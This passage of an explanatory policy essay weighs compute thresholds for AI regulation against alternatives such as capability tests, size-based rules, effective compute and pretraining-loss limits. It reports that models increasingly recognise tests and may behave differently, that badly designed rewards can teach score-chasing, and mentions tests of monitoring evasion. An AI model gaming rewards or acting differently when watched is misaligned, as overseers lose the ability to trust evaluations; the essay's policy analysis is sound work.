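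Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the forecasts for 10^26 may be too high, since one of the leading developers went most of 2026 without crossing that threshold. The forecasts also don't directly predict a regulator's workload. For example, Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules won't apply to models available only in China, but may apply to companies that modify someone else's model.

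The median forecasts imply that lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would only about double the number of models covered in 2028, so a single cut of that size looks manageable. But a threshold lowered repeatedly to match a capability with a three-month half-life falls 16-fold every year and soon covers models that thousands of developers can train, at which point it no longer singles out any models.

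Heim and Koessler see the same dilemma. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, because smaller runs become dangerous, and also a reason to raise it, because more small firms and universities fall under the rules. They say that raising it to save money means accepting more risk. One way to ease the conflict is to make the duties at the lower threshold very light, so that covering a harmless model adds little burden.

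### A first filter, and the alternatives

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the purpose of a threshold, which they see as only a first filter before a closer look. The EU AI Act works roughly this way, since a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

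This defence answers the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but it is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer look. Heim and Koessler also expected that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of compute scaling. That is harder to believe now that o1 and o3 have outscored the much larger GPT-4.5. Their defence still holds where a regulator can quickly lower the threshold or designate individual models below it, as the Commission can.

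An alternative is to test models directly for dangerous capabilities. Tests measure something closer to what a law is meant to prevent, and algorithmic progress doesn't make them less effective. But they come too late for a treaty meant to stop anyone from building dangerous models. Test results are also hard to convert into a level of risk, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR's *Notes* describe an experiment from November 2026 in which recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the setting looked fake.

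A rule can instead apply to developers above a certain size, as some of New York's duties do and as Anthropic proposes. Such a rule spares universities, and a company can't escape it by training more efficiently. But it doesn't cover small firms or secret projects, which can eventually train models that only a very large company could train before.

Relative thresholds keep the workload steady. If a rule covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But such a threshold rises over time, when it would need to fall to keep covering a fixed danger. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls to a third, a capability that is exactly at the threshold today will need only a twelfth of the threshold in a year and a 144th in two years.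 Developers would also have to know the size of their rivals' largest run, which most companies keep secret.

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A threshold set in effective compute would, in principle, account for algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. Measuring it requires an estimate of each developer's algorithmic efficiency, so all the uncertainty about the half-life carries over into the measurement. An inspector can't check that estimate by counting chips.

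In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting pretraining loss. A loss limit automatically accounts for better pretraining methods, since a developer who reaches the same loss with less compute still hits the limit. But it misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which is Kaplan's main objection for Anthropic. For example, GPT-4.5 would have faced restrictions before the more capable o3.

He also expects developers to manipulate the measure and to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with larger pretraining runs showed less misaligned behavior. Scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pretraining might therefore hold back the safer models, though Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested complicates the comparison.

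According to IT之家, Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, independent auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. Most of these depend on access that a company grants or a government compels. They would suit a domestic regulator better than rival states, which can count each other's chips but are unlikely to let each other's auditors into their labs.
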